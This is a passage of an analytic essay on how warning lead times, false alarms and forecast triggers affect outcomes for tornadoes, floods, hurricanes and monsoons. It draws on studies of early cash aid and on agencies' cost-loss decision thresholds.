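Sheltering from a tornado takes much less time than emptying a house, so the effectiveness curve should level off within minutes. Simmons and Sutter's *Tornado Warnings, Lead Times, and Tornado Casualties* (2008) estimated how warnings and their lead times affected deaths and injuries from tornadoes in the contiguous United States from 1986 to 2002, allowing for other differences between the tornadoes.

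Tornado warnings reduced injuries by more than 40% at some lead times. Deaths also fell as lead time increased to about 15 minutes, but longer warnings didn't reduce them further. According to Chatwin, a student researcher who reviewed the work, tornadoes with more than 30 minutes' warning were as deadly in the model as those with no warning. Simmons and Sutter's later book, *Economic and Societal Impacts of Tornadoes*, also reports that casualties didn't fall further with lead times beyond 15 minutes.

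The benefit of a longer warning would level off once people have enough time to reach shelter. A family that needs three minutes to reach its basement is as safe with a 15-minute warning as with a 40-minute one. Mobile-home residents who have to travel to a shelter may need longer, so an average for all residents could hide any benefit they get from the extra time.

It is harder to explain why long warnings would be as deadly as none. People with more time may do something dangerous, such as trying to drive away. In Live Science's *Early Tornado Warnings Not Always Helpful*, Simmons notes that eight of the 23 people killed in recent tornadoes in Oklahoma and Missouri were in cars, where people are in much more danger than at home. But Simmons didn't know whether the eight had been trying to escape, and the study had no information on how people died.

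### Long warnings come with different disasters

Another explanation is that tornadoes with long warnings are more dangerous to begin with. A strong tornado that stays on the ground for an hour is easier to detect, and towns far along its path get plenty of notice. A weak one may be over before anyone can issue a warning.

A simple comparison of deaths in tornadoes with short and long warnings can mislead. In an invented example, a long warning reduces deaths by a quarter in every kind of tornado. Of 100 tornadoes with short warnings, 90 are weak and 10 are strong, while of 100 with long warnings, 50 are weak and 50 are strong.

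| | Short warning | Long warning |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths per weak tornado | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| Deaths per strong tornado | 2 | 1.5 |
| Average deaths per tornado | 0.29 | 0.79 |

Tornadoes with long warnings kill nearly three times as many people on average as those with shorter warnings, even though a longer warning always helps, because stronger tornadoes tend to get longer warnings. Researchers can correct for this by comparing tornadoes of similar strength, but the correction is only as good as their measurements of strength and everything else that makes a tornado deadly. A few severe tornadoes also cause a large share of the deaths, so a small error in adjusting for their strength can change the estimated effect of a long warning. Estimates for injuries are more reliable because injuries are more common.

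For floods, the same problem probably makes long warnings seem more useful than they are. Rivers that rise slowly allow longer warnings, but they also give residents more time to save their belongings even if no one warns them. In the British survey, people saved more in floods that lasted over 12 hours, and Tunstall and colleagues suggest these floods may have developed slowly.

People who receive warnings also differ from those who don't. In the same survey, 47% of residents who already knew about their flood risk received a warning, compared with 23% of those who didn't. Nearly all of those who had been flooded indoors four or more times took action, compared with 76% of those flooded for the first time. Some of the £821 difference between warned and unwarned households may therefore be due to experience, so the benefit of the warnings could be even smaller.

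### Whether false alarms weaken the response

Roulston and Smith's compliance model assumes that people respond less when more warnings are false alarms. The strongest evidence for this comes from Simmons and Sutter's *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, which compares tornadoes in areas with different false alarm ratios. A one-standard-deviation increase in an area's ratio, a typical difference between areas, raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%. The ranges reflect different ways of defining the area and the period over which people might remember false alarms.

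The study measures casualties, so it only suggests that people had stopped responding. Areas with many false alarms may also have tornadoes that are harder to forecast or homes that give less protection. Trainor and colleagues (2015) looked at behaviour more directly. They interviewed about 800 people and found that those in counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to have taken protective action.

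Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) found in surveys of 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States that a county's false alarm ratio didn't predict whether people took protective action or how many false alarms they thought there had been. Dow and Cutter (1998) studied two hurricanes that threatened the Carolinas in 1996 and found that an unnecessary evacuation for the first had little influence on whether people left for the second.

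The surveys rely on what people say they did or would do, while the casualty study uses data from real tornadoes but can't show how people responded. The disagreement matters most to a forecaster who could give longer warnings by accepting more false alarms. Simmons and Sutter found that false alarms and lead time affect casualties by about the same amount, so in their estimate the extra false alarms would cancel the benefit of the longer warnings. If Lim and colleagues are right, people would still respond to the earlier warnings, but the extra time would help most of them only a little once they have enough to reach shelter.

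## Experiments with early forecasts and early aid

Disasters that allow long warnings tend to differ from those that don't, so it is hard to tell from records of real events what the extra time is worth. An experiment can separate the effect of timing from the effect of the disaster. If researchers randomly choose which villages beside a river receive money before a flood and which receive the same amount afterwards, both groups go through the same flood. Any difference between them that is too large to be due to chance comes from the timing.

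In most of these experiments, aid agencies pay poor households when a forecast meets a trigger, a condition fixed in advance, instead of waiting for reports of damage. The results are easy to misread because they can bear on three questions. Researchers can test whether aid helps by comparing people who received it with people who received none, but to test whether earlier aid helps more, they need a comparison with people who received the same aid later. Whether the forecast was worth acting on also depends on how often the agency pays and no flood follows.

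### Cash before the 2020 flood in Bangladesh

In July 2020 the World Food Programme (WFP), the United Nations' food aid agency, sent 4,500 taka each to 23,434 poor households along the Jamuna River in Bangladesh by mobile phone. This was enough for about two weeks of food. *The Importance of Being Early?* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2026) estimates the effects of these payments.

On 4 July, forecasts gave a more than 50% chance that the river would reach a level it passes about once in five years. WFP then began phoning households to check their details. A second trigger released the money on 11 July, and more than half of the households received it on 14 July, three days before the predicted peak at the main gauge. The water peaked later in many villages, so on average the money arrived seven days before the local peak. After a severe flood in 2019, similar payments had reached households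 100 days after the peak.

WFP could pay only people with a working account at one mobile-money company, so instead of a randomised trial, Pople and colleagues compared 6,803 households that WFP paid with 2,235 from the same lists and villages that it couldn't pay. The table shows the main differences after adjusting for household characteristics.

| Outcome | Without cash | With cash |
|---|---|---|
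| Did anything to prepare | 53% | 59% |
| Moved livestock to safety | 17% | 21% |
| Bought food before the peak | 38% | 42% |
| Lost goats, sheep or pigs | 31% | 28% |
| Went a whole day without eating during the flood | 29% | 11% |
| Children ate three meals the day before the survey, about three months later | 80% | 84% |

The largest difference was in hunger during the flood, which fits with 91% of recipients saying they spent some of the money on food or water. The figures for going a whole day without eating come from a smaller survey five months after the payment, so they rely on people's memories. The effects on preparation and losses were modest.

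Households with a working account had slightly more schooling and may have differed in other ways that the survey missed. When Pople and colleagues looked only at people with no schooling, the effects on welfare were similar, but those on preparation and losses were no longer statistically significant. The payment may also have acted as a warning, since only 60% of the households that received no cash remembered being warned before the flood.

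If the money helped because people used it to prepare, those with more time before the water peaked should have prepared more. Pople and colleagues tested this by comparing households that all received cash on 14 July but lived in villages where the water peaked at different times. An extra day made no clear difference to preparation or losses. It was associated with slightly better meals for children and higher life satisfaction, but neither result held up after a correction for testing many outcomes. The abstract of an earlier version, *The importance of being early*, stated that acting a day earlier improves welfare, but the 2026 abstract omits this claim.

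The study is therefore reasonable evidence that cash helps people through a flood. It can't show whether cash before the peak helps more than cash soon afterwards, because the comparison households received nothing from the programme.

### The same payment before or after a flood

Three randomised trials have compared early and late payments of the same size. In all of them, both groups received flood warnings.

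| Trial | Households surveyed | Amount | Early payment | Late payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria, 2022 | 1,450 | About $400 | About a month before the flood | 7 November, after the flood |
| Nepal, 2022 | 2,212 | $115 | From two days after the peak | About six weeks after the peak |
| Bangladesh, 2024 | 4,721 | $41 | Two days before the peak | One or two months after the peak |

Only the Nigerian households had weeks to use the money before the flood. The trigger combined river and rainfall data with the probability of a flood. The International Rescue Committee, the aid organisation that ran the programme, expected 14 days' notice, but the flood peaked about a month after the trigger. According to the committee's *Acting Before Disaster Strikes* (2023), the early group took more precautions, such as harvesting early, storing food and moving family members. They were also less likely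 to cut meals, borrow or sell animals to get by, and invested more in livestock and farm equipment.

In December, the trial found no significant difference between the groups in diet, spending or well-being. The late group had received $400 only a month earlier, and the early group more than four months earlier. About 94% of households in both groups had an acceptable diet, which left little room for a difference. The advantage in coping also doesn't appear in every measure. In December, 59% of the early group counted as food secure, compared with 64% of the late group.

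Diets had improved greatly since the spring, when only 35% to 37% of households had an acceptable diet. But every household in the trial received cash, so the trial can't separate the effect of the cash from the effect of the season.

*Fast Action for Floods* (Christian, Dunsch and colleagues, 2025) reports the trials in Nepal and Bangladesh, which assigned whole villages to early or late payment. Both trials used river forecasts from the Global Flood Awareness System together with national forecasts or warnings. In Nepal, the trigger came on 8 October, the river peaked the next day and the first money arrived on 11 October. The World Food Programme says the trigger came three days before severe flooding. On either account, the money came too late for anyone to prepare with it, so the Nepalese trial compares fast relief with slow relief.

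In Bangladesh, two days may have been enough to buy food or move animals. Christian and colleagues date the trigger to 18 June in one part of their paper and 4 July in another. If the earlier date is right, the money arrived more than two weeks after the trigger, and people could have used that time to prepare.

### Whether earlier cash helped more

Christian and colleagues first surveyed households two to four weeks after the early payment. Across the two countries, the early group was 4.2 percentage points more likely to have an acceptable diet, up from about 76%. They ate meat 12% more often, had fewer symptoms of depression and anxiety, and were more satisfied with their lives. In Bangladesh, they had also borrowed $9 less and saved $3 more. However, the late group had not yet received anything, so these results again compare cash with no cash.

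By the next survey, both groups had received the money, and there was no clear difference between them in diet or mental health. If paying early had only brought the same benefit forward, the late group should have been ahead, because its money was more recent. Christian and colleagues conclude that early payment is a net gain, because the early group was better off at first and no worse off later.

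The two groups could also have been level because the effect of the early money had worn off and the late money had done little. A third group of villages in Bangladesh, which had still received nothing, makes this less likely. Households that had received money before the flood peak scored 2.2 points higher than that group on WFP's food consumption score, which averaged about 47, so the benefit of the early money had lasted at least six weeks. Those that had received it two weeks before the survey scored 1.1 points higher than the third group, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap between the early and late groups could also be due to chance, so the trial doesn't show that the early money was still helping more than the late money at the time of the survey.

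Most differences had disappeared by the last surveys, three months after the peak in Bangladesh and almost eight months after it in Nepal. Early payment had no clear effect on assets or on how much land people planted. It seems to have helped by shortening a period of hunger and stress rather than by preventing flood damage.

The effectiveness curve for this kind of aid therefore doesn't fall to zero when the flood arrives. Cash for food can still help a week after the peak, though the household may already have gone hungry or borrowed at high interest. Cash for harvesting early or moving livestock has to arrive early enough for people to finish the work before the flood, and only the Nigerian trial gave them ample time.

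### What it costs to pay early

In Nigeria, the programme cost $695 per household for early payments and $598 for late ones, including the cash. The International Rescue Committee's *Livelihoods Cost-Effectiveness Brief* (2023) attributes about half of the $97 difference to setting up the warning system. Without those setup costs, the difference falls to $48, and $21 of that reflects a change in the exchange rate. Once the system exists, paying early costs about $27 more per household.

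With a fixed budget, the agency could have reached 16% more households in the first year by paying everyone late. In later years it could reach only about 5% more, so early cash would need to do slightly more good per household than late cash to justify the extra cost. These estimates depend on the assumption that 70% of the set-up costs were due to the early payments.

Early payment isn't always more expensive. The 2020 payments in Bangladesh had half the operational cost of a similar response in 2019, according to a United Nations report cited by Pople and colleagues.

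Part of the cost comes from work that an agency must do before it knows whether a flood is coming. The charity GiveDirectly describes such work in *How AI helped send cash just before floods hit in Nigeria* (2025). In 2022 it had registered too few people in Kogi State and could pay them only after major flooding. In 2024 it let people register by text message months ahead, and 38,000 did so in two weeks. It then released money when Google's AI flood model forecast that water would cover at least 20% of a community's area.

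This time, 3,250 people received $105 between 15 and 53 days before the peak on 21 October. Another 1,400 had to wait for identity checks and received their money three days after the peak, although GiveDirectly's summary counts them as paid before it. Registration is a cheap first step that makes later action possible, but it helps only if the agency finishes the checks in time.

GiveDirectly reports that the share of recipients facing food shortages fell from 97% to 7% and that weekly incomes more than doubled. This is weak evidence for early payment because there was no comparison group and the recipients had also received a second payment of $210 to help them recover. Some of the improvement may have come from the end of the flood.

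### When the flood doesn't come

A flood followed the trigger in all of these programmes, so the studies don't measure what happens after a false alarm. Pople and colleagues argue that forecasts for the Jamuna are accurate enough for the benefits of early payment to outweigh the cost of errors, and they show how closely the forecast followed the river in 2020. But we can't tell from one well-predicted flood how often the trigger would be wrong.

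A payment after a false alarm still helps a poor household, so the agency loses only the difference between that benefit and what the money could have done in a real flood. Suppose a payment does 150 units of good if it arrives before a flood, 120 if it arrives afterwards and 80 if there is no flood. An agency with money for one payment can act on the forecast or keep the money until a flood has happened, here or elsewhere. Ignoring any cost of keeping the money, it should pay early if

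150p + 80(1 − p) > 120, or equivalently p > 40/70, which is about 57%.

This is the general threshold from the cost-loss model, with a cost of 40 for a false alarm and a saving of 30 for a hit. The threshold would be 80% if the payment did no good without a flood, and 25% if it did 110 units of good without one.

The example shows why the three questions need separate answers. Aid helps here whether or not there is a flood, and early aid helps more than late aid if there is one. But the agency should still keep its money if the forecast gives a 40% chance of a flood. A trial in which the flood happens can estimate the 150 and the 120, but the agency also needs the 80 and a calibrated probability to decide.

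Waiting also lets the agency see who was flooded. Christian and colleagues deliberately excluded this advantage by choosing the recipients in both groups before the flood. Only 39% of the surveyed households in Bangladesh and 47% in Nepal had water in their homes, so an agency that waited could in principle give these households more than twice as much for the same total cost. Paying only them would miss other people who needed help, since 79% of the Nepalese households reported damage to their farms. But if better targeting raised the value of late payments from 120 to 140, the threshold for paying early would rise from 57% to about 86%.

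### Monsoon forecasts and the sowing deadline

Forecasts can also help people who receive no aid, if they can change their own plans in time. Indian farmers have to decide how much land to plant, which crops to grow and how much to spend on seed and fertiliser before they know when the monsoon will start. Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2024), in *The value of forecasts*, tested whether an early forecast improves these decisions. They randomly assigned 250 villages to receive a forecast of the monsoon's start, insurance or neither.

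The trial took place in the state of Telangana and, according to IPS News, used forecasts from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research that can predict the monsoon's arrival four to six weeks ahead. The institute's model gives a probability for each possible start date, which the researchers could summarise for farmers as a likely range. A forecast a few days ahead might be more accurate, but by then many farmers would already have bought their seed.

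How a farmer should respond to the forecast depends on when they already expected the monsoon to start, and EPIC (2025), a research institute at the University of Chicago, found that farmers disagree widely about this. A forecast of 15 June would be good news for a farmer who expected the monsoon on 25 June, but bad news for a neighbour who expected it on 5 June.

*Long range forecasts as climate adaptation* reports, from the same trial, that farmers who received good news planted more land, spent more on inputs and did less business outside farming. Their farm profits also rose, unless flooding affected them. Farmers who received bad news planted less land and earned less from farming, but did more other business. Burlig and colleagues found that farmers also changed which crops they grew.

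A farmer who expects a short season may do better to plant less and earn money elsewhere, so lower farm profits after bad news don't necessarily mean that the forecast was harmful. Overall, the forecasts raised an index of welfare by 0.06 standard deviations, a small gain. The effect on some farmers can be larger than this average, because the forecast changes little for those who already expected the right date.

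The farmers bore the consequences of any errors in the forecast, so this trial comes closer than the cash trials to testing whether a forecast is worth acting on. But villages in the same region share the same monsoon, so adding villages makes the estimate for that season more precise without showing much about how the forecasts would perform in other years.

Tests on many past seasons can fill part of this gap if they count the errors that matter to farmers. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026) evaluates AI forecasts of the monsoon's start and counts a forecast as a false alarm if it would lead farmers to plant much too early. Seeds planted that early may germinate long before there is enough rain, and the crop may fail. The study also uses probability forecasts, citing research that farmers prefer them, but that preference doesn't show whether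 farmers act at the right probability.

The definition of the event also matters. In *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (2026), the monsoon has started only if the first wet spell is heavy enough and no ten-day dry spell follows within 30 days. In focus groups, farmers generally didn't regard rain in April or May as part of the monsoon, so forecasting it would probably not have changed their plans. The researchers therefore counted only dates after the monsoon had reached Kerala, the first part of India to receive it.

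## How agencies set their triggers

An agency that will have only hours or days to respond often decides months earlier which forecasts it will act on. This trigger may specify a lead time, a probability, an event size, or all three. In theory the probability should be C/(eL), adjusted for the value of waiting, but several agencies chose their triggers in other ways.

### A timetable for leaving New Orleans

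The US Marine Forces Reserve has about 1,600 people in New Orleans. Before a hurricane, its commander works through six decisions. *The Hurricane Decision Simulator* (Regnier and MacKenzie, 2018) lists them by the hours left before 39-mph winds arrive.

| Hours left | Decision |
|---|---|
| 96 | Send advance staff to set up an alternate headquarters |
| 96 | Send liaison officers to local emergency centres |
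| 72 | Send the rest of the relocation staff |
| 72 | Activate the group that will stay behind in an evacuation |
| 60 | Evacuate or shelter in place |
| 48 | Transfer command to the alternate headquarters |

The earlier *A Hurricane Decision Simulator for the U.S. Marine Corps Reserve Forces* (MacKenzie and Regnier, 2015) counts the same hours from landfall. This matters because strong winds arrive well before the storm's centre. If they came 12 hours before the centre, an evacuation ordered 60 hours before landfall would have only 48 hours of safe travel.

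The timetable contains no probabilities, so the commander still has to judge whether a strike is likely enough to justify each step. The arrival time is also uncertain, as more than a fifth of 48-hour forecasts between 1976 and 2000 were off by over 18 hours on the time of landfall.

MacKenzie and Regnier built a simulator so that staff could practise these decisions. It shows a fictional storm with a new forecast every six hours, and users decide whether to take each step when it comes due. Users who decline get the same choice again at the next forecast, so they are choosing between acting now and waiting.

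How much waiting delays an evacuation depends on when other people plan to leave. Louisiana evacuates the public in phases that start 50, 40 and 30 hours before landfall. Marines who leave 30 to 40 hours before landfall get caught in the traffic and may reach their alternate headquarters in Fort Worth, Texas, a day or more late. Deciding at 60 hours gets them out before most of the public leaves.

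An evacuation costs $250,000 to $300,000 a day and typically lasts 7 to 14 days if a hurricane strikes, for a total of about $1.8 million to $4.2 million. In one practice scenario, the forecast 59 hours before landfall gives a 22% chance of hurricane-force winds. Evacuating at that point would be worthwhile if it would prevent more than about $8 million to $19 million in losses should those winds arrive. At the value per life that Kolen and van Gelder used, that is about one to three deaths. The true threshold is probably lower, because people can return sooner after a false alarm.

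MacKenzie and Regnier don't put a money value on the avoidable loss, but they leave out flood damage to the buildings because no decision at 96 hours can reduce it. This is the same as using eL instead of L. The cost is harder to settle because evacuation money comes from outside the Reserve's budget, and they consider it debatable how much the commander should count it. The disruption to normal work may be the larger cost.

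Almost 200 staff had trained with the simulator by 2018. In an experiment with 157 engineering students, practice made them more likely to change their decisions, and perhaps slightly more willing to wait in difficult cases. The experiment didn't test whether the new decisions were better.

### The Navy's conditions of readiness

US military bases prepare for tropical cyclones in numbered stages. Navy Region Southeast's *Basic Tropical Cyclone COR Definitions* defines condition 4 as destructive winds being "possible" within 72 hours, and condition 3 as their being "possible" within 48 hours. At condition 2 they are "anticipated" within 24 hours, and at condition 1 within 12 hours. Destructive winds are sustained winds of at least 50 knots, or about 58 mph.

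These words don't give a commander a probability to act on. In *Tropical Cyclone Strike Probability Forecasting*, a 1978 report for the Navy, Jarrell took "possible" to mean at least 5% and "expected", the word then in use, to mean at least 50%. On a map, this put conditions 2 and 3 too far apart and conditions 1 and 2 too close together, so Jarrell tried a more gradual scale for typhoon-force winds of 65 knots. *Objective guidance for use in setting tropical cyclone conditions of readiness* (Sampson, Schumacher and colleagues, 2012) describes a newer scale for 50-knot winds.

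| Condition | Time window | Typical action | Jarrell's scale | 2012 guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 72 hours | Track the storm and review plans | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 48 hours | Take preliminary precautions | 10% | 6% |
| 2 | 24 hours | Carry out the local storm plan | 20% | 8% |
| 1 | 12 hours | Take all possible precautions | 33% | 12% |

Both scales are based more on earlier practice than on costs and losses. Jarrell's 20% and 33% correspond to five and three warnings for every strike, which were roughly the rates for US hurricane watches and warnings at the time. Schumacher, DeMaria and colleagues (2010) took the thresholds for an experimental version of the newer guidance from hurricane watches and warnings issued between 2004 and 2008 (*Objective tropical cyclone warning guidance using Monte Carlo wind speed probabilities*). The final thresholds were meant to catch as many strikes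 as possible, with false alarms a secondary concern.

The thresholds rise as the storm approaches, which fits the theory if later precautions cost more or achieve less, but they rise by a factor of only 2.4. According to Sampson and colleagues, condition 4 may involve little more than obtaining emergency supplies, while the steps before condition 1 are far more expensive and disruptive. Under the rule, such similar thresholds are justified only if the later steps also avoid far more damage. Supplies that cost very little could be worth buying at a probability well below 5%. Navy Region Southeast keeps its bases at condition 5, the lowest stage, from June to November whatever the forecast, which is an "always act" policy for a very cheap measure.

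Jarrell applied the cost-loss rule to ships. Sending a ship out of a typhoon's way cost about $10,000 and could prevent $1 million to $5 million in damage. Jarrell concluded that ships should move at probabilities above 1% to 5%, but dividing the cost by the preventable damage gives thresholds of only 0.2% to 1%.

A forecast for Typhoon Fran in September 1976 shows how a deadline can override the probability scale. Buckner Bay, on Okinawa, had a 28% chance of typhoon-force winds within 24 hours. That was too low for condition 2 if "expected" meant 50%, but high enough on the gradual scale. But commanders may have to finish moving ships and aircraft before winds reach 30 knots, and there was a 55% chance of 30-knot winds within 12 hours. Jarrell advised that a prudent commander might order condition 2 at once, whatever the chance of typhoon-force winds.

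Forecasters recommend a condition, but the commander decides. On Okinawa this is the commander of the 18th Wing. Stars and Stripes' *Typhoon season primer for those new to the Pacific* stresses that no stage has a set starting time. According to DVIDS, the US military's media service, the condition reflects the weather across the whole island. Kadena Air Base may therefore have to prepare for winds forecast only at Naha.

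Agencies may need different thresholds for starting and ending a warning. *Probabilistic Guidance for Tropical Cyclone Inland Wind Watches and Warnings* describes a new aid for US forecasters that recommends a warning when the wind probability passes one threshold and ends it only when the probability falls below a lower one. Using a lower threshold to end the warning makes economic sense if staying prepared costs less than preparing again. It also keeps the warning from switching on and off when the probability hovers around either threshold.

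### Releasing aid money before a disaster

Humanitarian agencies write early action protocols, which set in advance the forecast that will trigger action, the actions to take and the funding. *The Future of Forecasts*, a guide the Red Cross Red Crescent Climate Centre produced with the UK Met Office, reports that Red Cross and Red Crescent societies in at least 30 countries were using or developing such pre-approved plans. The agency makes the main decision when it approves the plan, so it doesn't have to debate whether to act while a flood is approaching.

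A plan can have one trigger for getting ready and another for releasing the money. In Bangladesh in 2020, the World Food Programme's first trigger, a greater than 50% chance of severe flooding, only started phone calls to households. The theory of staged action suggests that such a cheap step could start at a much lower probability, if the agency can accept more false starts.

*Bridging forecast verification and humanitarian decisions* (Lopez, Coughlan de Perez and colleagues, 2018) uses the value of past forecasts to choose the magnitude, probability and lead time that should release funds. If the trigger is set for larger floods, each flood threatens greater losses, but the agency acts less often. A longer lead time may make action more effective but usually makes the forecast less accurate.

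Lopez and colleagues argue that agencies must count the harm from acting in vain and state what they want the trigger to achieve. An agency can maximise cost-effectiveness or "satisfice", which means accepting any trigger that avoids enough of the loss. It should also check whether the trigger still works if the agency's estimates of cost and loss are wrong.

Agencies with different aims can choose different thresholds. On the White Cart in Glasgow, a 20% threshold saved the most money for households with a cost-loss ratio of 0.2, but an agency that had to catch every flood would choose 10%. An agency that thought the ratio might be as high as 0.7 would do better with 60%, since that was the only one of the three thresholds that saved money at both ratios.

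Published returns on early action provide a rough check on which thresholds might be reasonable. The Red Cross Red Crescent Climate Centre quotes a United Nations estimate that each dollar spent on early action brought benefits of $2.50 to $7.20 in four case studies. If the disaster happened in all four cases and the action would have brought no benefit without it, the thresholds would be 1/7.2 to 1/2.5, or 14% to 40%. If the estimates already allow for false alarms, the thresholds should be lower. They should also be lower if the aid helps people even when no disaster comes, but higher if late aid would do nearly as much good.

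### Three ways to set a flood threshold

England's Environment Agency must decide when to close tidal barriers, put up temporary defences and issue flood warnings. In *Applying probabilistic flood forecasting in flood incident management*, Dale, Ji and colleagues (2013) developed three methods for the agency's staff, and presented them as illustrations rather than fixed procedures.

The basic method relies on judgement and suits cheap early steps. For example, staff might open an incident room three to six days ahead if the chance of flooding is at least 20%. The simplified method sets the threshold at C/(eL), the cost of an action divided by the average damage it avoids. If closing a barrier costs £100,000 and avoids £500,000 of damage, the threshold is 20%.

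The detailed method also accounts for how high the water might rise. It estimates the damage that acting would avoid at the peak water level in each ensemble member, then compares the average with the cost of acting. In an example for the Colne Barrier in eastern England, closing the barrier costs £4,000. Nine of 24 ensemble members go above the action level of 3.3 metres, and the average damage avoided across all 24 is £101,144, so staff should close it.

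The methods can disagree when a flood is unlikely. If only the lowest of those nine members were above the action level, the chance of passing that level would be 4% and the average damage avoided about £1,100, too little to justify closing the barrier. If only the highest were above it, the average damage avoided would be about £21,400, but the chance would still be 4%, so a single probability threshold can't distinguish between the two forecasts.

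All three methods compare acting now with not acting. None of them subtracts the value of waiting for the next forecast, which could be important when a forecast gives much more time than a barrier needs to close.

Staff can also overrule the result because of what Dale and colleagues call "softer" factors, but they should record why. Some of these factors belong in the calculation. For example, a music festival beside the river increases the possible loss. Putting up defences can be useful training even if no flood comes, which reduces the net cost of a false alarm. A history of missed floods, however, may show that the forecasts are biased, in which case the agency should correct them or adjust the threshold permanently instead of relying on the duty officer to remember the bias.

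Recent flooding nearby is harder to justify as a reason to act sooner. It may have left people more vulnerable, but it may just make officials more afraid of being wrong again.

### One warning for people with different losses

Public warnings often combine likelihood and impact in a risk matrix, a grid that gives each combination a colour. In the UK, the colours run from green through yellow and amber to red. In *A decision theoretic approach for issuing natural hazard warnings*, Economou, Stephenson and colleagues propose starting with a table of the loss from each combination of warning and weather, then issuing the warning with the lowest expected loss.

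They made up loss tables for an insured householder and for a forecaster who would be embarrassed by mistakes. Both lose 100 if a green warning precedes very heavy rain. If an amber warning precedes a nearly dry day, the householder loses 30 and the forecaster loses 50.

Suppose a day will bring either more than 30 mm of rain or less than 18 mm. If the chance of heavy rain is q, the householder's expected loss is 5 + 65q with a yellow warning and 30 − 15q with an amber one, so amber is better when q is above 25/80, or 31%. The next table gives the chance of heavy rain needed for each colour, calculated the same way. The last column uses the rule in a Met Office tool that suggests warnings to forecasters.

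| Warning | Householder | Forecaster | Met Office tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 14% | Never the best choice | Any chance above zero |
| Amber | 31% | 36% | 20% |
| Red | 50% | 67% | 60% |

Economou and colleagues tested the loss tables on forecasts for Devon made 24 hours ahead. When very heavy rain fell, there was a 25% chance that the warning had been only green or yellow with the forecaster's losses, compared with 3% with the householder's. The forecaster's table never led to a red warning, and the Met Office tool produced one all winter. The results show that forecasters and the public can need different warnings from the same forecast, but they don't show which rule is best, because the losses were invented.

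The Met Office tool's rule also doesn't account for lead time, so the same probabilities give the same colour whether people have a day or an hour to prepare. Separate loss tables for different lead times would fix this. With only an hour left, an amber warning would prevent less damage, so the loss after it would be closer to the loss after a green one.

### Why triggers differ from the formula

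Agencies often don't know how effective their actions are. *Decision-centric approach to Impact Based Forecast verification* (2024), from ICPAC, East Africa's regional climate centre, lists assessing whether decisions and actions worked as one of the main difficulties in evaluating forecasts. If effectiveness could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, the highest possible threshold is four times the lowest. Agencies may then feel safer copying past warnings than choosing a number.

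One yes-or-no warning can't use the right threshold for every user, even if the agency knows each user's e. Economou and colleagues suggest an online service where people enter their losses once and then receive personal warnings. That might work for householders, but a city can't tailor an evacuation to each resident's preferences.

Blame can raise or lower a trigger. Suppose an action costs 10 and avoids 40 of the loss. A false alarm then costs 10 more than doing nothing, and a miss costs 30 more than a hit, so the threshold is 10/(10 + 30), or 25%. If embarrassment adds 20 to the official's own loss from a false alarm, the official's threshold rises to 30/(30 + 30), or 50%. If blame instead adds 60 to the official's loss from a miss, the threshold falls to 10/(10 + 90), or 10%. Economou and colleagues' forecaster is blamed more for false alarms, while someone responsible for a naval base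 full of ships and aircraft is probably blamed more for misses. A low threshold isn't necessarily too cautious, because if misses destroy public trust and so weaken the response to later warnings, that harm belongs in the calculation.

Limited budgets usually raise the threshold. If a fund can pay for only one response a year, spending the money today leaves nothing for a more certain disaster next month. If keeping the money has an expected value of v, the threshold becomes (C + v)/(eL). With a cost C of 10 and an avoidable loss eL of 40, a v of 6 raises the threshold from 25% to 40%. Unless the fund can carry the money over, v falls towards the end of the year and the best threshold falls with it, so a protocol with one fixed probability can't stay at the best threshold all year.

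### The case for simple rules

A fixed threshold can capture most of the benefit without matching the formula exactly, as long as it isn't far too high or too low. For households on the White Cart with a ratio of 0.2, the yearly saving was about 3% smaller with a 10% threshold than with 20%, the best threshold tested. With a 60% threshold, it was a third smaller.

Simple rules also help people who have little experience of the event. On average, a hurricane of category 3 or above makes landfall at New Orleans once every 19 years, so a commander may never face one there. Regnier and MacKenzie cite this lack of practice as a reason for building the simulator. Staff can rehearse a fixed timetable, and other organisations can plan around it. A rule written in advance also lets others check whether officials followed it. It makes it harder for officials to put off a decision because it is unpleasant,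 which may have happened in the Dutch flood exercise.

Some simple rules need updating more often than others. Jarrell criticised the Navy's old rules of thumb, which drew a danger area around a storm based on typical forecast errors. The area was too small when a storm was hard to predict and too large when it was easy, and it would have become outdated as forecasts improved. A probability threshold can stay the same as forecasts improve if they stay calibrated, because better forecasts change how often the agency acts but not C/(eL). The agency would still have to revise the threshold if it learned to prepare faster, or if better forecasts made it worth waiting longer.
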